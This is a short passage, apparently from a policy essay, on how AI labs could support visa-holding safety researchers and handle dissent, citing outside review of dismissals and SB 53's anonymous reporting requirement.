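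A lab can prepare for departures before any dispute. Each year, it can sign letters describing a researcher's confidential achievements, so that she doesn't have to ask for them after a dispute. It can pay for a few hours with an immigration lawyer who advises only her. It can also check in advance which transfers between safety teams would need a government filing, so that a researcher who wants to change agendas gets an answer in days.

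Clearer rules on dissent would help both citizens and visa holders. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. When a lab plans to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern, it could also have the decision reviewed by someone outside that person's chain of command and then give written reasons. SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. Anonymity is harder to keep on a team of six, where everyone knows who ran the experiment.
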